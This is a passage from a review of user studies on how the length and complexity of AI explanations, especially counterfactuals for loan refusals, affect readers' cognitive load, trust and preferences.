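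The result for lines may not apply to less careful readers. Researchers in both studies told participants to put accuracy before speed, and kept only those who did well enough in practice. Such careful participants take longer over a harder explanation, while others might skim it and get it wrong. Narayanan and colleagues did find that accuracy fell as rule lists got longer, though the result was clear only in the medical version. In that version, accuracy rose with the number of new concepts. They suggest that difficult material sometimes makes people slow down and think more carefully.

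These figures come from rule lists, not counterfactuals, so they don't measure how many seconds an extra change adds. Someone using a rule list can find the line that applies and ignore the others, but C only works if the applicant makes all six changes. In that respect a change is more like one of the new concepts, since Narayanan and colleagues designed their lists so that people needed every concept to answer. But "savings $1,800 instead of $1,500" doesn't require learning a new term. The time a change adds could plausibly be anywhere between that of an extra line and that of a new concept.

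In the "would the answer change?" questions, participants also had to work out the new outcome for themselves, whereas a counterfactual states it. The extra 14 to 20 seconds are therefore closer to the time an applicant would need to answer a question that the letter leaves open, such as whether B would still work if they fell slightly short of its card-debt target.

### The same information in different charts

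Rule lists are text, but many explanations use charts. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, set out to measure how much effort each part of a chart costs. Their charts explained a model that predicted house prices from up to 12 features, such as the number of students per teacher in local schools. In a first study, 305 people each memorized one of 27 versions. The researchers timed them and fitted the formula

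$$\log t = 0.039\,C + 0.071\,L + 0.048\,B + \text{other terms},$$

where $t$ is the reading time, $C$ is the number of segments in the curved graphs (a new segment starts wherever a curve changes direction), $L$ is the number of straight-line graphs and $B$ is the number of bars. The other terms include the person's age and how well they remembered the charts. Because the formula predicts a logarithm, each element multiplies the reading time. Taking the logarithm as natural, one more bar makes it about 5 percent longer, and going from four bars to twelve makes it nearly half as long again.

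A bar and a straight-line graph can show the same relationship, but the graph adds about one and a half times as much to the logarithm of reading time as the bar does. This difference is extraneous load, which comes from how information is presented. But the formula explains only about a third of the variation in reading times, so it predicts any one person's reading time poorly.

Abdul and colleagues then tested three explanations of the house-price model on 398 new participants. The simplest used only bars, the fullest used a grid of line graphs, and COGAM, which they had designed, mixed the two. People took longer to read the fullest explanation than the other two and remembered it less well, but they did not rate it as more effortful. The average rating of mental effort was 5.77 out of 7, and the researchers suggest that people found all three so demanding that the scale had little room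 to show a difference. Each person also saw only one explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with.

The order reversed when people had to use the explanations. Participants saw their charts again and answered questions of the form "if this factor changes from $a$ to $b$, by how much does the price change?" They made the largest errors with the simplest explanation and the smallest with the fullest. One participant complained that the bars left them "doing a large portion of the math". The simplest explanation therefore took less effort to read but more to use. It also showed each relationship as a straight line, which made it less accurate to begin with.

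These participants were unusually good at reading charts. Abdul and colleagues required a score of at least 80 percent on a chart-reading test, and only about a fifth of the 1,858 people who attempted the second study got through. Ordinary loan applicants would probably find all three explanations harder.

### Two features against eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues varied the number of features more directly, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for some people, and eight features for others. Half of each group could see the formula. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

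The short formula is easy to apply. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. A one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet comes to $840,000. The long formula has six more terms.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict ($p < 0.001$). Those who saw the long formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. The long formula contained everything needed to calculate the answer, so presumably many people didn't finish the sum. The researchers had predicted that the short formula would do best, but they noticed only afterward that the long one did worst. That result is unlikely to be a fluke, since it appeared in both experiments.

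People who could see a formula also corrected one kind of mistake less than people who couldn't. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where people gave their own estimates before seeing the model. It came back in the fourth, which used only the two-feature model, but not for people who also saw a warning that the apartment was unusual.

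The distraction theory fits these results, and it means that even a two-feature formula can take up enough attention to matter. If counterfactuals have a similar effect, an applicant who is busy comparing C's twelve values might not notice that the bank has recorded the wrong card debt. (The short visible model didn't lead people to follow its prices more closely than the long hidden one did, so being easier to understand did not obviously earn it more trust.)

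### Counterfactuals and reported effort

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure cognitive load with counterfactuals. In it, 288 people acted as loan officers and accepted or rejected eight applications, each with eleven features. One group had no help, and another saw an AI's recommendation with its confidence and accuracy. Four more groups also saw an explanation, which for one group was a set of three counterfactuals, side by side, with the changed values highlighted. After each decision, people rated its difficulty from 1 to 7.

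People found the counterfactuals harder to understand than a bar chart of each feature's contribution ($p = 0.015$). But Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals reduced cognitive load when the AI's recommendation was right ($p = 0.0009$). This could happen if an explanation is hard to read but makes the decision easier, for instance by showing that an applicant would have needed a much higher income to qualify.

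The finding needs some caution because Cau and Spano looked for it only after testing their main hypotheses, and they measured load with a single question about the whole task, not about reading the explanation. They also tested the gap in load between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, which was about half a point wider with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals may have widened the gap by reducing load when the AI was right or by increasing it when the AI was wrong.

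Still, the study suggests that the amount of information on the screen is a poor measure of load. Another group saw three similar past applications in almost the same layout as the three counterfactuals, also with the differences highlighted. The applications took up about as much room but had no measurable effect on load.

Cau and Spano also tested whether load depends on the reader's "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. If it does, a bank could give long explanations to people who like them. They measured the trait with six questions and split participants into two groups at the median. Among the 192 who saw explanations, the groups did not differ detectably in accuracy ($p = 0.78$) or load ($p = 0.47$). Splitting at the median loses information because it separates people with nearly equal scores, but using the full scores gave no significant result either.

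Cau and Spano cite a 2021 study of meal choices by Buçinca and colleagues in which people with a low need for cognition did find the task more mentally demanding. Cau and Spano think the loan task may have been complicated enough to be hard for everybody. There is still little basis for choosing the length of a loan explanation by the applicant's personality.

### Which kinds of length cost most

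Of the additions to an explanation that Lage and colleagues tested, leaving readers to work out an outcome slowed them the most, and it was the only one that clearly made them less accurate. This also explains why the shortest chart in COGAM did worst when people had to use it. The 13-word version of C is quick to read, but the applicant has to guess which "small improvements to six items" would have changed the decision.

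Unfamiliar terms take the next most effort, especially if the reader has to look up their meaning elsewhere. Extra words probably take less, though none of these experiments varied the wording while keeping the content the same. The extra effort of reading several alternatives is unknown, because Cau and Spano always showed three counterfactuals.

Reading extra changes, which algorithms are designed above all to avoid, seems to take a moderate amount of effort. If a change takes as long to read as a line in a rule list, C, which has five more changes than A's one, would take 5 to 19 seconds longer to read. If each change takes as long as a new concept, C would take 23 to 42 seconds longer. That is not much for someone who has just lost a $15,000 loan and will read the letter once. But a loan officer who reads a hundred such explanations a day could spend up to 70 extra minutes on them.

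## Does that effort make people trust the system less?

The extra seconds that C takes to read matter to a bank only if the effort lowers the applicant's trust in the suggested changes or in the system that produced them. Several researchers have found lower trust among people under mental strain. Others have found that people follow a system's mistakes more when its explanations are hard to use, or that longer explanations make people more confident in its answers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies created effort in different ways and measured different kinds of trust.

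### Why effort might lower trust

One proposed reason is processing fluency, psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in information. People may treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, so a sentence that is hard to read seems less likely to be true, even to a reader who couldn't name anything wrong with it. If so, C's six changes would seem less believable in a 51-word sentence than in a tidy table, and a better layout would restore the lost trust without removing any changes.

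Another possibility is that people decide, more or less consciously, whether an explanation is worth reading. An applicant can give up on C after the second change without concluding that the bank's model is bad. What they do next depends on the options they have without the explanation.

A longer explanation also gives the reader more to disagree with. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each suggested change has a 10 percent chance of striking the applicant as absurd, independently of the others. Then the chance that at least one does is 10 percent for A and 47 percent for C. The culprit in C might well be the advice to have four open credit lines instead of five. Reading effort plays no part in this, so clearer wording wouldn't help, and it could even hurt by making the odd suggestion easier to notice. (Extra changes also make it more likely that C mentions whatever the applicant believes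 really mattered, which could make it more convincing.)

An experiment that only compares long explanations with short ones can't tell these three mechanisms apart, and they call for different remedies.

### Trust ratings under mental load

*Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust* (Zhou, Arshad and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether mental load changes trust. The 42 participants, most of them researchers, budgeted for water pipe inspections. In each task, they saw performance curves for two models that predicted pipe failures, along with a budget recommended by an automated assistant. They could accept the recommendation or make their own estimate, and then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 9. To create mental load, the experiment also required them to remember 3, 5, 7 or 9 random digits throughout the task.

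The curves came in three versions: plain lines, lines with separate bands, and lines with overlapping bands. The bands showed how uncertain each of the two models was. When the bands overlapped, people trusted the assistant less with nine digits in mind than with three ($p < 0.001$). With nine digits in mind, they also trusted it less after seeing separate bands than after seeing plain lines ($p < 0.003$). Both results fit the idea that people distrust information they don't have the capacity to work through.

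Zhou and colleagues also conclude that showing uncertainty raises trust when load is low, but their tests don't establish this. At three digits, overlapping bands produced significantly more trust than separate ones ($p < 0.006$), but neither kind clearly produced more trust than the plain lines. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* better supports this half of the conclusion. In that 2020 study, 190 people predicted apartment rents with a model's help, and their answers stayed closer to the model's when they could see its uncertainty.

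For counterfactuals, the main limitation is that the load came from the digits people had to remember, not from the display. An applicant who reads the bank's letter while looking after a toddler is roughly like someone remembering nine digits, and can reasonably be expected to trust a complicated letter less. But the experiment doesn't show that a complicated letter creates enough load by itself to put off a calm reader. People with only three digits to remember trusted the overlapping bands more than the non-overlapping ones, though the overlapping bands are arguably harder to read.

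Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction*, found a similar pattern without adding a second task. Participants looked for matching pairs among face-down markers and could ask a robot for help. Those with higher cognitive load, estimated from the width of their pupils, reported less trust after the game.

It is hard to tell whether high load lowered players' trust or the reverse. Some players learned at the start that their robot had an error rate of 3 percent, and others that the rate was 50 percent. Someone paired with the second robot has good reason to distrust it and so to memorize the markers themselves, in which case their low trust would have caused their high load.

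Trust ratings can also fall without people changing what they do. Ahmad and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Biros, Daly and Gunsch in which people under high load trusted an automated system less but kept relying on it, presumably because they had no effort to spare for doing the work another way.

### When checking costs too much

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, develop this thought into a cost-benefit account. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by it, while simply accepting the answer takes almost no effort. In a simplified form, let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $v$ the value of a right answer, and $c$ the cost of checking, expressed in money. If checking always reveals the right answer, it is worthwhile when

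$$p\,v > c.$$

If an AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a right answer is worth 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when a right answer is worth 1 cent. A harder explanation raises $c$, the effort of checking. Once $c$ exceeds $pv$, the chance that the AI is wrong times the value of a right answer, people stop checking, even if they don't dislike or distrust the AI.

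Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, or read it as a list of directions beside the maze, such as "left, left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could catch the mistake. The highlights and the directions contained the same information and differed only in how much work they took to use.

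People followed wrong suggestions more often with the written directions than with the highlights, in both medium and hard mazes. Those with written directions followed them about as often as people who had no explanation. In another study, the path changed color after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, as the account predicts.

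The last study measured how much people would give up for an easier explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with an explanation as well. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits more for highlights than for written directions. That is only about 2 cents, but it shows that people value an explanation partly for the effort it saves.

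So hard explanations led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes, not to reject the AI. A researcher who measured trust only by compliance might record this as higher trust. But the experiments provide little evidence about attitudes, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from influencing the results. They always described the AI's answers as suggestions, didn't state its accuracy, and gave no feedback during the main task. Someone who struggled with bad explanations for months might well come to distrust the system that produced them.

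Another difference is that a maze solver who stops reading can still accept the answer on the screen with one click, whereas a loan applicant who abandons C has nothing to accept and so probably does nothing. The same unwillingness to read would look like trust in the maze task and like rejection in the loan case, even if neither person's opinion of the system had changed.

### Disappointed readers

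Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) comes closer to a loan refusal than the maze studies, in which nobody had received bad news. Its 103 participants were taking an online course and learned their grades for an essay. Fellow students had graded the essays, and an algorithm had adjusted the grades for harsh and lenient graders.

One group read a 14-word sentence that stated the grade. Another read 57 words that also described the adjustment, including the phrase "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". A third group read this description and also saw the individual grades their peers had given and how the algorithm had adjusted them. Everyone then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. In the table, "lower than expected" means more than two points below the grade the student had given their own essay.

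| What students saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and description of the method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description and individual peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The amount of information had no detectable effect on trust overall ($p = 0.42$), but it did affect the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest ($p = 0.035$). Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure builds trust among disappointed people and that giving them too much information erodes it again.

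This result is weak evidence for short explanations, because hard-to-read prose seems not to have been the problem. The 57-word description was four times as long as the single sentence and much harder to read, yet disappointed students who received it reported *more* trust. Processing fluency would predict the opposite. The third group also received raw grades, which may have shown them that their graders disagreed or that the algorithm had lowered their grades. This additional information seems more likely to have given students something to object to than to have tired them out.

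Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers either confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Students reported understanding the process less when they saw the raw grades than when they read only the description, which supports the first explanation. But one of the four questions in the trust score was about understanding, so confusion would lower the score even if it didn't change how fair or accurate students thought the grading was.

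The drop from 3.72 to 2.77 could also be partly due to chance, because each group had only 30 to 39 people before it was split by expectations. Kizilcec tested whether disappointed students differed from the others at each level of information, but doesn't report a test comparing disappointed students in the second group with those in the third.

### Meal planning and breast cancer

Two studies from 2025 examined trust and effort in medical decisions. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer questions about meals for managing diabetes, using one of six kinds of decision aid. Participants rated the system before and after the task. With text explanations, ratings rose from 5.1 to 5.8 for complexity ($p = 0.008$) and from 4.7 to 5.6 for reliability ($p = 0.048$). Trust fell from 5.2 to 4.9, but that change could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.37$). People can evidently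 find a system both more complicated and more reliable.

With only 18 people per aid, the study could have missed a moderate fall in trust. But trust fell by similar amounts with visual explanations (5.3 to 5.1) and displays of the AI's confidence (5.2 to 5.0), and neither aid significantly raised ratings of complexity. So if these small falls are real, complexity is probably not the cause.

Other aids in the study deliberately made people think harder, for example by having the AI ask them questions about its suggestion. Chen and colleagues suggest that the added effort and closer scrutiny reduced trust. But these are separate explanations, because someone who examines a suggestion more closely may trust it less after finding a fault in it. If a designer removed the questions to save effort, people would also lose that chance to find faults.

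Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose ultrasound images of breast tissue. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with increasing supporting detail: probabilities, the suspected location of the tumor, and finally areas marked with high or low confidence. When the AI reported low confidence, the clinicians trusted it less and took longer over the diagnosis. When it reported high confidence, they trusted it more and also made mistakes by following it.

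Slow decisions and low trust went together here, but the slowness probably did not cause the distrust. A doctor who learns that a prediction is uncertain has good reason both to trust the system less and to look at the image again. Similarly, a bank that logs how long applicants spend on each letter could blame the letter's length for distrust that came from an implausible suggestion, which applicants stopped to reread.

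Rezaeian and colleagues also found that some explanation features raised stress. But all clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to stress in the later, more detailed stages.

### Longer explanations that people trusted more

The clearest evidence against the claim comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 179 people read a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models wrote explanations of three lengths. Depending on the model, the long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Each length came in versions that expressed low, medium and high confidence, so the long explanations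 weren't simply the more confident ones.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it made none. People were also more confident with short explanations than with none (a Bayes factor above 100). But the added confidence didn't make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by guessing. It happened 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with only the answer and the statement of confidence.

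The longest of these explanations are about twice as long as C written out as a sentence, and they raised trust. So extra words don't generally put people off. But there are a few reasons why extra changes in a counterfactual might still do so:

- The long explanations contained more reasons, not just more words, and extra reasons all support the same answer. Extra changes in a counterfactual add to what the applicant has to do.
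- Most participants knew too little about the exam questions to judge the reasoning, so they may have taken its length as a sign of competence. Loan applicants know a good deal about their own finances.
- Participants could skim an explanation and still give an estimate. An applicant has to read every change in C in order to follow it.

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, also found that people usually favored fuller explanations. They gave each of 698 people one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and asked them to rank six explanations of the decision. Across the scenarios, people ranked the "complete" explanation, which listed all the causes, highest for trust and for everything else they judged. It was less popular in the loan scenario, where people favored a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who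 had received the loan, both of which mentioned only a few causes. Ahn and colleagues think these suit situations where a person either wins or loses.

The ranking may have favored the complete explanation, because people saw all six side by side and could tell what the shorter ones left out. An applicant who gets a single letter from the bank can't make that comparison and may not notice what the letter leaves out.

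People's comments on their rankings support the idea that longer explanations work partly by mentioning what the reader already believes. In 135 comments, people said they judged an explanation by whether it mentioned a particular feature. In the loan scenario this was usually employment or income, and one person wrote that "income matters". An applicant with this view might accept A at once. They might also accept C, which includes a small rise in income, and reject B, which is shorter than C but doesn't mention income.

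Ahn and colleagues argue that reactions to explanations also depend on personal traits such as age, education and decision-making style. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on any particular trait. Cau and Spano found no detectable difference among their loan officers by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that this trait changed the effect of explanations in hard mazes, although an exploratory analysis found some sign that it did in medium mazes.

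### Ranges and demonstrated trust

But a longer counterfactual could affect trust differently from a longer argument. The closest test is *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), which compared counterfactuals that gave exact values with ones that gave ranges. VanNostrand and colleagues had found slightly higher reported trust with ranges, but Röber and colleagues measured demonstrated trust instead.

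They recruited 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanations, one saw how much each feature mattered, one saw counterfactuals with exact values, and one saw counterfactuals with ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at 50,000 less. After 40 houses, participants saw 30 more and chose for each one whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the AI. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card, so they had a reason to choose whichever they thought would be more accurate.

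People who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations ($p < 0.01$). The other two groups did not. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior, but they don't report a direct test of ranges against exact values on this measure. Two groups can hardly differ from each other even when only one of them differs significantly from the control group. The estimated effect of ranges is also suspiciously large. Taken literally, it means that a given person's odds of choosing the AI were about 54 times as high with ranges as without explanations. This kind of model can produce such a figure when many people choose the AI for nearly every house and others for almost none.

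The effect also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, which they did for half of the houses. People in every group then chose the AI most of the time, presumably because they felt less able to judge the price themselves.

Still, there is no sign that the additional numbers in a range reduced trust in the AI. Reading them may not have taken much extra effort, since the group with ranges and the group with exact values both finished in about 25 minutes. So the experiment shows that a counterfactual can contain more information without losing trust, but it doesn't show what happens when the extra information is hard to process.

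### The untested link

None of these experiments varied the number of changes in a counterfactual and then measured trust, so the claim that long counterfactuals make people trust a system less is an inference. It is based on the findings that people take longer over longer rule lists and that people under heavy mental load give lower trust ratings. It also requires that a few more changes create enough load to lower trust, which is an assumption.

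That assumption is doubtful for a letter like C, because the applicant doesn't have to memorize it, whereas Zhou and colleagues' participants had to remember nine digits while doing something else. If the applicant does trust C less than A, it is more likely because one of its six changes looks odd, or because the applicant doubts that such small changes could have decided the outcome.

An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers could use refusals that have several valid counterfactuals and randomly show each participant a counterfactual with one, two, four or six changes, keeping the total size of change the same. Half would see it as a sentence and half as a table. Participants would rate their trust in the suggested changes and in the system separately, then choose between following the counterfactual and making their own plan, with a bonus if the plan worked. The researchers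 would need about 175 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups.

The results would help to identify the mechanism. If more changes lowered trust when presented in sentences but not in tables, processing fluency would be the best explanation. If trust fell equally in both formats, and mainly among people who called a particular change absurd, the cause would be the content of the changes. If people shown six changes spent no longer on the page than people shown two, they had probably stopped reading.

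## Do people like the shortest counterfactual best?

Nobody has tested whether extra changes lower trust, but there is some evidence on whether people prefer counterfactuals with fewer changes. Designers generally assume that they do. *FCx* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals, still tries to change as few features as possible "to make the explanation more interpretable". But in CounterEval, complexity hardly predicted satisfaction, and in other studies people often found a single feature too little. The preference for short counterfactuals is clearest when people treat them as plans to carry out.

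### The two-change limit

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual "good" if it changes one or two features and "bad" if it changes more. In their example, an app tells a man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach that he is over the alcohol limit for driving. The good counterfactual is that he would have been under the limit if he had spread the drinks over an hour and a half. The bad one changes how long he drank, how much he drank, whether he had eaten, and his gender. Most people would surely prefer the first. But the second would be a poor explanation even if four changes were acceptable, because one of them is to the man's gender.

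Other researchers had justified short counterfactuals by the limits of working memory. Keane and Smyth instead cite research on how people learn categories. When people learn to sort unfamiliar items, they prefer the items to differ in one feature because that makes the task easier, unless they already know how the features are related. Loan applicants usually do know, for example, that people with higher incomes tend to have more savings, so the argument is weaker for loans. Keane and Smyth also acknowledge that nobody in explainable AI had specifically tested whether fewer changes are better. The limit on the number of changes was a working assumption, and *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) kept it.

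The limit is hard to meet with real cases. Keane and Smyth took 20 standard datasets and compared pairs of cases on opposite sides of each decision. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1 percent of the pairs differed in only one or two features. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, almost all pairs differed in at least five. These percentages can make good counterfactuals seem too scarce, though, because each applicant needs only one. If a bank had refused 300 people and approved 300, there would be 90,000 pairs. Even if every refused applicant had one good counterfactual, only 0.3 percent of the pairs would be good.

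A year later, Keane was more critical of the assumption. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), the review of 100 methods that Domnich and colleagues cite, argues that the claim rests on intuition. Most designers never named an ideal number of changes, and the numbers given by the few who did ranged from one or two to between 8 and 30. The user studies that had shown a general benefit from counterfactuals used only single changes, so they could not show whether two would have been better or worse.

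According to Keane and colleagues, the first direct tests came from Förster's group at the University of Ulm, which also ran the house-price study of coherence. People rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. Keane and colleagues still recommend a low limit on the number of changes, but mainly because it makes a demanding benchmark for comparing algorithms.

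### One, two or three features

In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues tested small numbers of features more systematically in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*. They showed 280 people explanations of a model's credit risk predictions. Some saw plain reasons ("because X, the prediction is P"), some saw counterfactuals, and some saw a wordier kind with an added "even if" clause. Each person rated eight explanations, which named one, two or three features.

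| Number of features | People who found the explanation understandable | People who found it detailed enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 75% | About 35% |
| 2 | Over 80% | About 50% |
| 3 | Over 80%, slightly below two features | About 60% |

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that two features is the "sweet spot" for understandability. Three features did best for detail. Neither result favors explanations with a single feature.

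However, these figures combine all three kinds of explanation. Plain reasons became more understandable with each added feature, while "even if" explanations became less so, and the peak at two features may come from averaging these opposite trends. Counterfactuals were about equally understandable with one, two or three features, so a designer who shows only counterfactuals has no reason to expect a peak at two.

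The rise in the ratings for detail has a similar problem. People were most likely to find the "even if" explanations detailed enough (over half did, against about 40 percent for the other two kinds). But the breakdown by kind and number of features contains no "even if" explanation with one feature. So the one-feature group lacked the kind most often rated detailed enough, which could account for part of the jump from 35 to 50 percent. It can't account for the further rise to 60 percent, because all three kinds appear with both two and three features.

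The percentages for understandability are also hard to reconcile. In the breakdown by kind and number, even the most understandable explanations got positive answers from only about 75 percent of people, so no combination of them should reach 80 percent. Perhaps the two calculations treated "I don't know" answers differently. The small difference between two and three features is too uncertain to base a rule on.

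A second or third feature apparently didn't make counterfactuals noticeably harder to understand, and it probably made explanations in general seem less skimpy. This is mildly encouraging for candidate B, which lowers both the card debt and the loan amount. We can infer little from this about candidate C, because it changes six features, not two or three.

### Ratings that may be upside down

Liedeker and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's ratings of counterfactuals are related to measures that algorithms can compute. They had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. About 24 people rated each one. They then computed seven measures for every counterfactual, including the number of changes, the size of change and completeness.

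They measure completeness by adding up the importance of the model's five most important features for the case, then taking the share that belongs to features the counterfactual changes. Suppose the five features in the loan example have a total importance of 10, of which income has 4, card debt 3 and the loan amount 2. Candidate A, which changes only income, has a completeness of 0.4, and B has 0.5. Adding a change can't lower completeness under this definition, but changing an unimportant feature doesn't raise it.

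Across all 85 counterfactuals, the number of changes had almost no correlation (between −0.1 and 0.1) with the average of the five ratings. The only measure with a clear correlation was the "trust score" ($r = 0.31$), which is high when the altered case resembles real cases that received the new outcome. The trust score accounts for just under 10 percent of the variation in ratings.

The results for the separate datasets were different. For counterfactuals about whether a mushroom was edible, several measures, including the number and size of changes, correlated negatively with satisfaction and sufficiency of detail (−0.38 to −0.64). Liedeker and colleagues interpret this as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. Completeness, the trust score and the independence of the changed features correlated positively with several ratings of the obesity counterfactuals (0.37 to 0.52), which the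 researchers see as a preference for fuller explanations. They found no clear pattern for heart disease.

Unfortunately, these interpretations could be the wrong way round. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so a low number was a good rating. The paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations, and the reversal matters:

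| Correlation | Meaning if the researchers reversed the scale | Meaning if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: negative for number of changes | People preferred fewer changes | People preferred more changes |
| Obesity: positive for completeness | People preferred more complete explanations | People preferred less complete explanations |
| All datasets: positive for trust score | People preferred altered cases that resembled real ones | People preferred altered cases that did not |

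The published averages seem to be on the original scale, not a reversed one. Understandability has the lowest average of the five ratings, at 1.87. On the original scale, this means that people found most of the explanations understandable, much as they had in the 2024 study. On a reversed scale, it would mean that they found most of them hard to understand, which is unlikely for a simple table with the changes highlighted. But the result for the trust score makes more sense if the ratings were reversed, since people would presumably like realistic cases better. The researchers may have reversed the ratings for the correlations but not for the averages. Until someone checks the data, the mushroom result shouldn't count as evidence for short counterfactuals, nor the obesity result as evidence for fuller ones.

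The pattern of correlations differed between mushrooms and obesity, so a rule that works for one subject may not work for another. Liedeker and colleagues suggest that this might be because the mushroom model had two categories and the obesity model had seven. But the heart disease model also had two, and its results didn't resemble the mushroom results.

The study was also too small to rule out moderate effects. Each dataset had 25 or 30 counterfactuals, enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The researchers tried to predict the ratings with each of the 127 combinations of the seven measures, and most of these models did worse than guessing the average rating. With so few counterfactuals, this would probably happen even if two or three of the measures mattered.

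### Three features or six

None of these studies shows whether people would accept an explanation as long as C. The closest evidence is from *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021), which compared explanations with three and six features. The study used conjoint analysis, a marketing method in which people choose repeatedly between products (here, explanations) that differ in several ways. A statistical model then estimates how much each difference matters to their choices.

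In the first study, 216 people chose between explanations of why a customer had seen an online advertisement or been refused a loan. In both cases, they preferred explanations with six features to those with three. Based on the model's estimates, if two explanations differed only in length, an average participant would choose the one with six features about 72 percent of the time for loan refusals and about 66 percent of the time for advertisements.

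A second study with 960 people covered approved and refused loans for laptops and houses. People again preferred six features, except for refused laptop loans, where the difference was not significant. This exception can't be due only to people wanting less explanation when little is at stake, because they did prefer six features for approved laptop loans.

The preference for six features might not apply to counterfactuals. Participants always chose between a counterfactual and a ranking of the most important features, one with three features and the other with six, so nobody chose between a short counterfactual and a long one. Ramon and colleagues report a single preference for length across both formats, which could come from a strong preference for long rankings even if people don't care how long counterfactuals are. This is plausible because plain reasons benefited from extra features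 in the 2024 study by Liedeker and colleagues, but counterfactuals did not.

The participants were also choosing for an imaginary customer, such as "Vero", who had seen a fashion advertisement. Reading about six of Vero's reasons is easier than being told to change six things about one's own finances.

People seem to prefer shorter counterfactuals when choosing a plan. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* describes a pilot study in which 20 people saw 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, and chose the one they found more acceptable. They chose the one with fewer changes about 69 percent of the time and the one with the smaller total change about 64 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that neither measure captures people's preferences well enough.

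That conclusion is fair if the goal is to predict each choice, but 69 percent still means that people picked the shorter plan more than twice as often as the longer one. The researchers had also made the task difficult for simple measures. They only used pairs in which one plan had the smaller total change and the other was easier by their own estimate of how hard each feature is to change. (Participants often disagreed with these estimates. One would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government one than borrow less.)

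In several cases, people chose a plan only because the other one required an implausibly large change to some feature. The main danger of choosing the shortest counterfactual is that it may require such a change, as candidate A does with its 60 percent raise.

The pilot study and the conjoint studies therefore don't really conflict, because people can welcome six features as reasons but dislike having to act on all six. Tominaga and colleagues' car-loan study found a similar difference between reasons and plans.

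### More causes and more words

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people prefer simple explanations. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes both sides. In a 2007 experiment by Lombrozo, people explained an alien's two symptoms. They preferred a single disease that caused both to a combination of two diseases, and switched only when the combination was at least ten times as probable.

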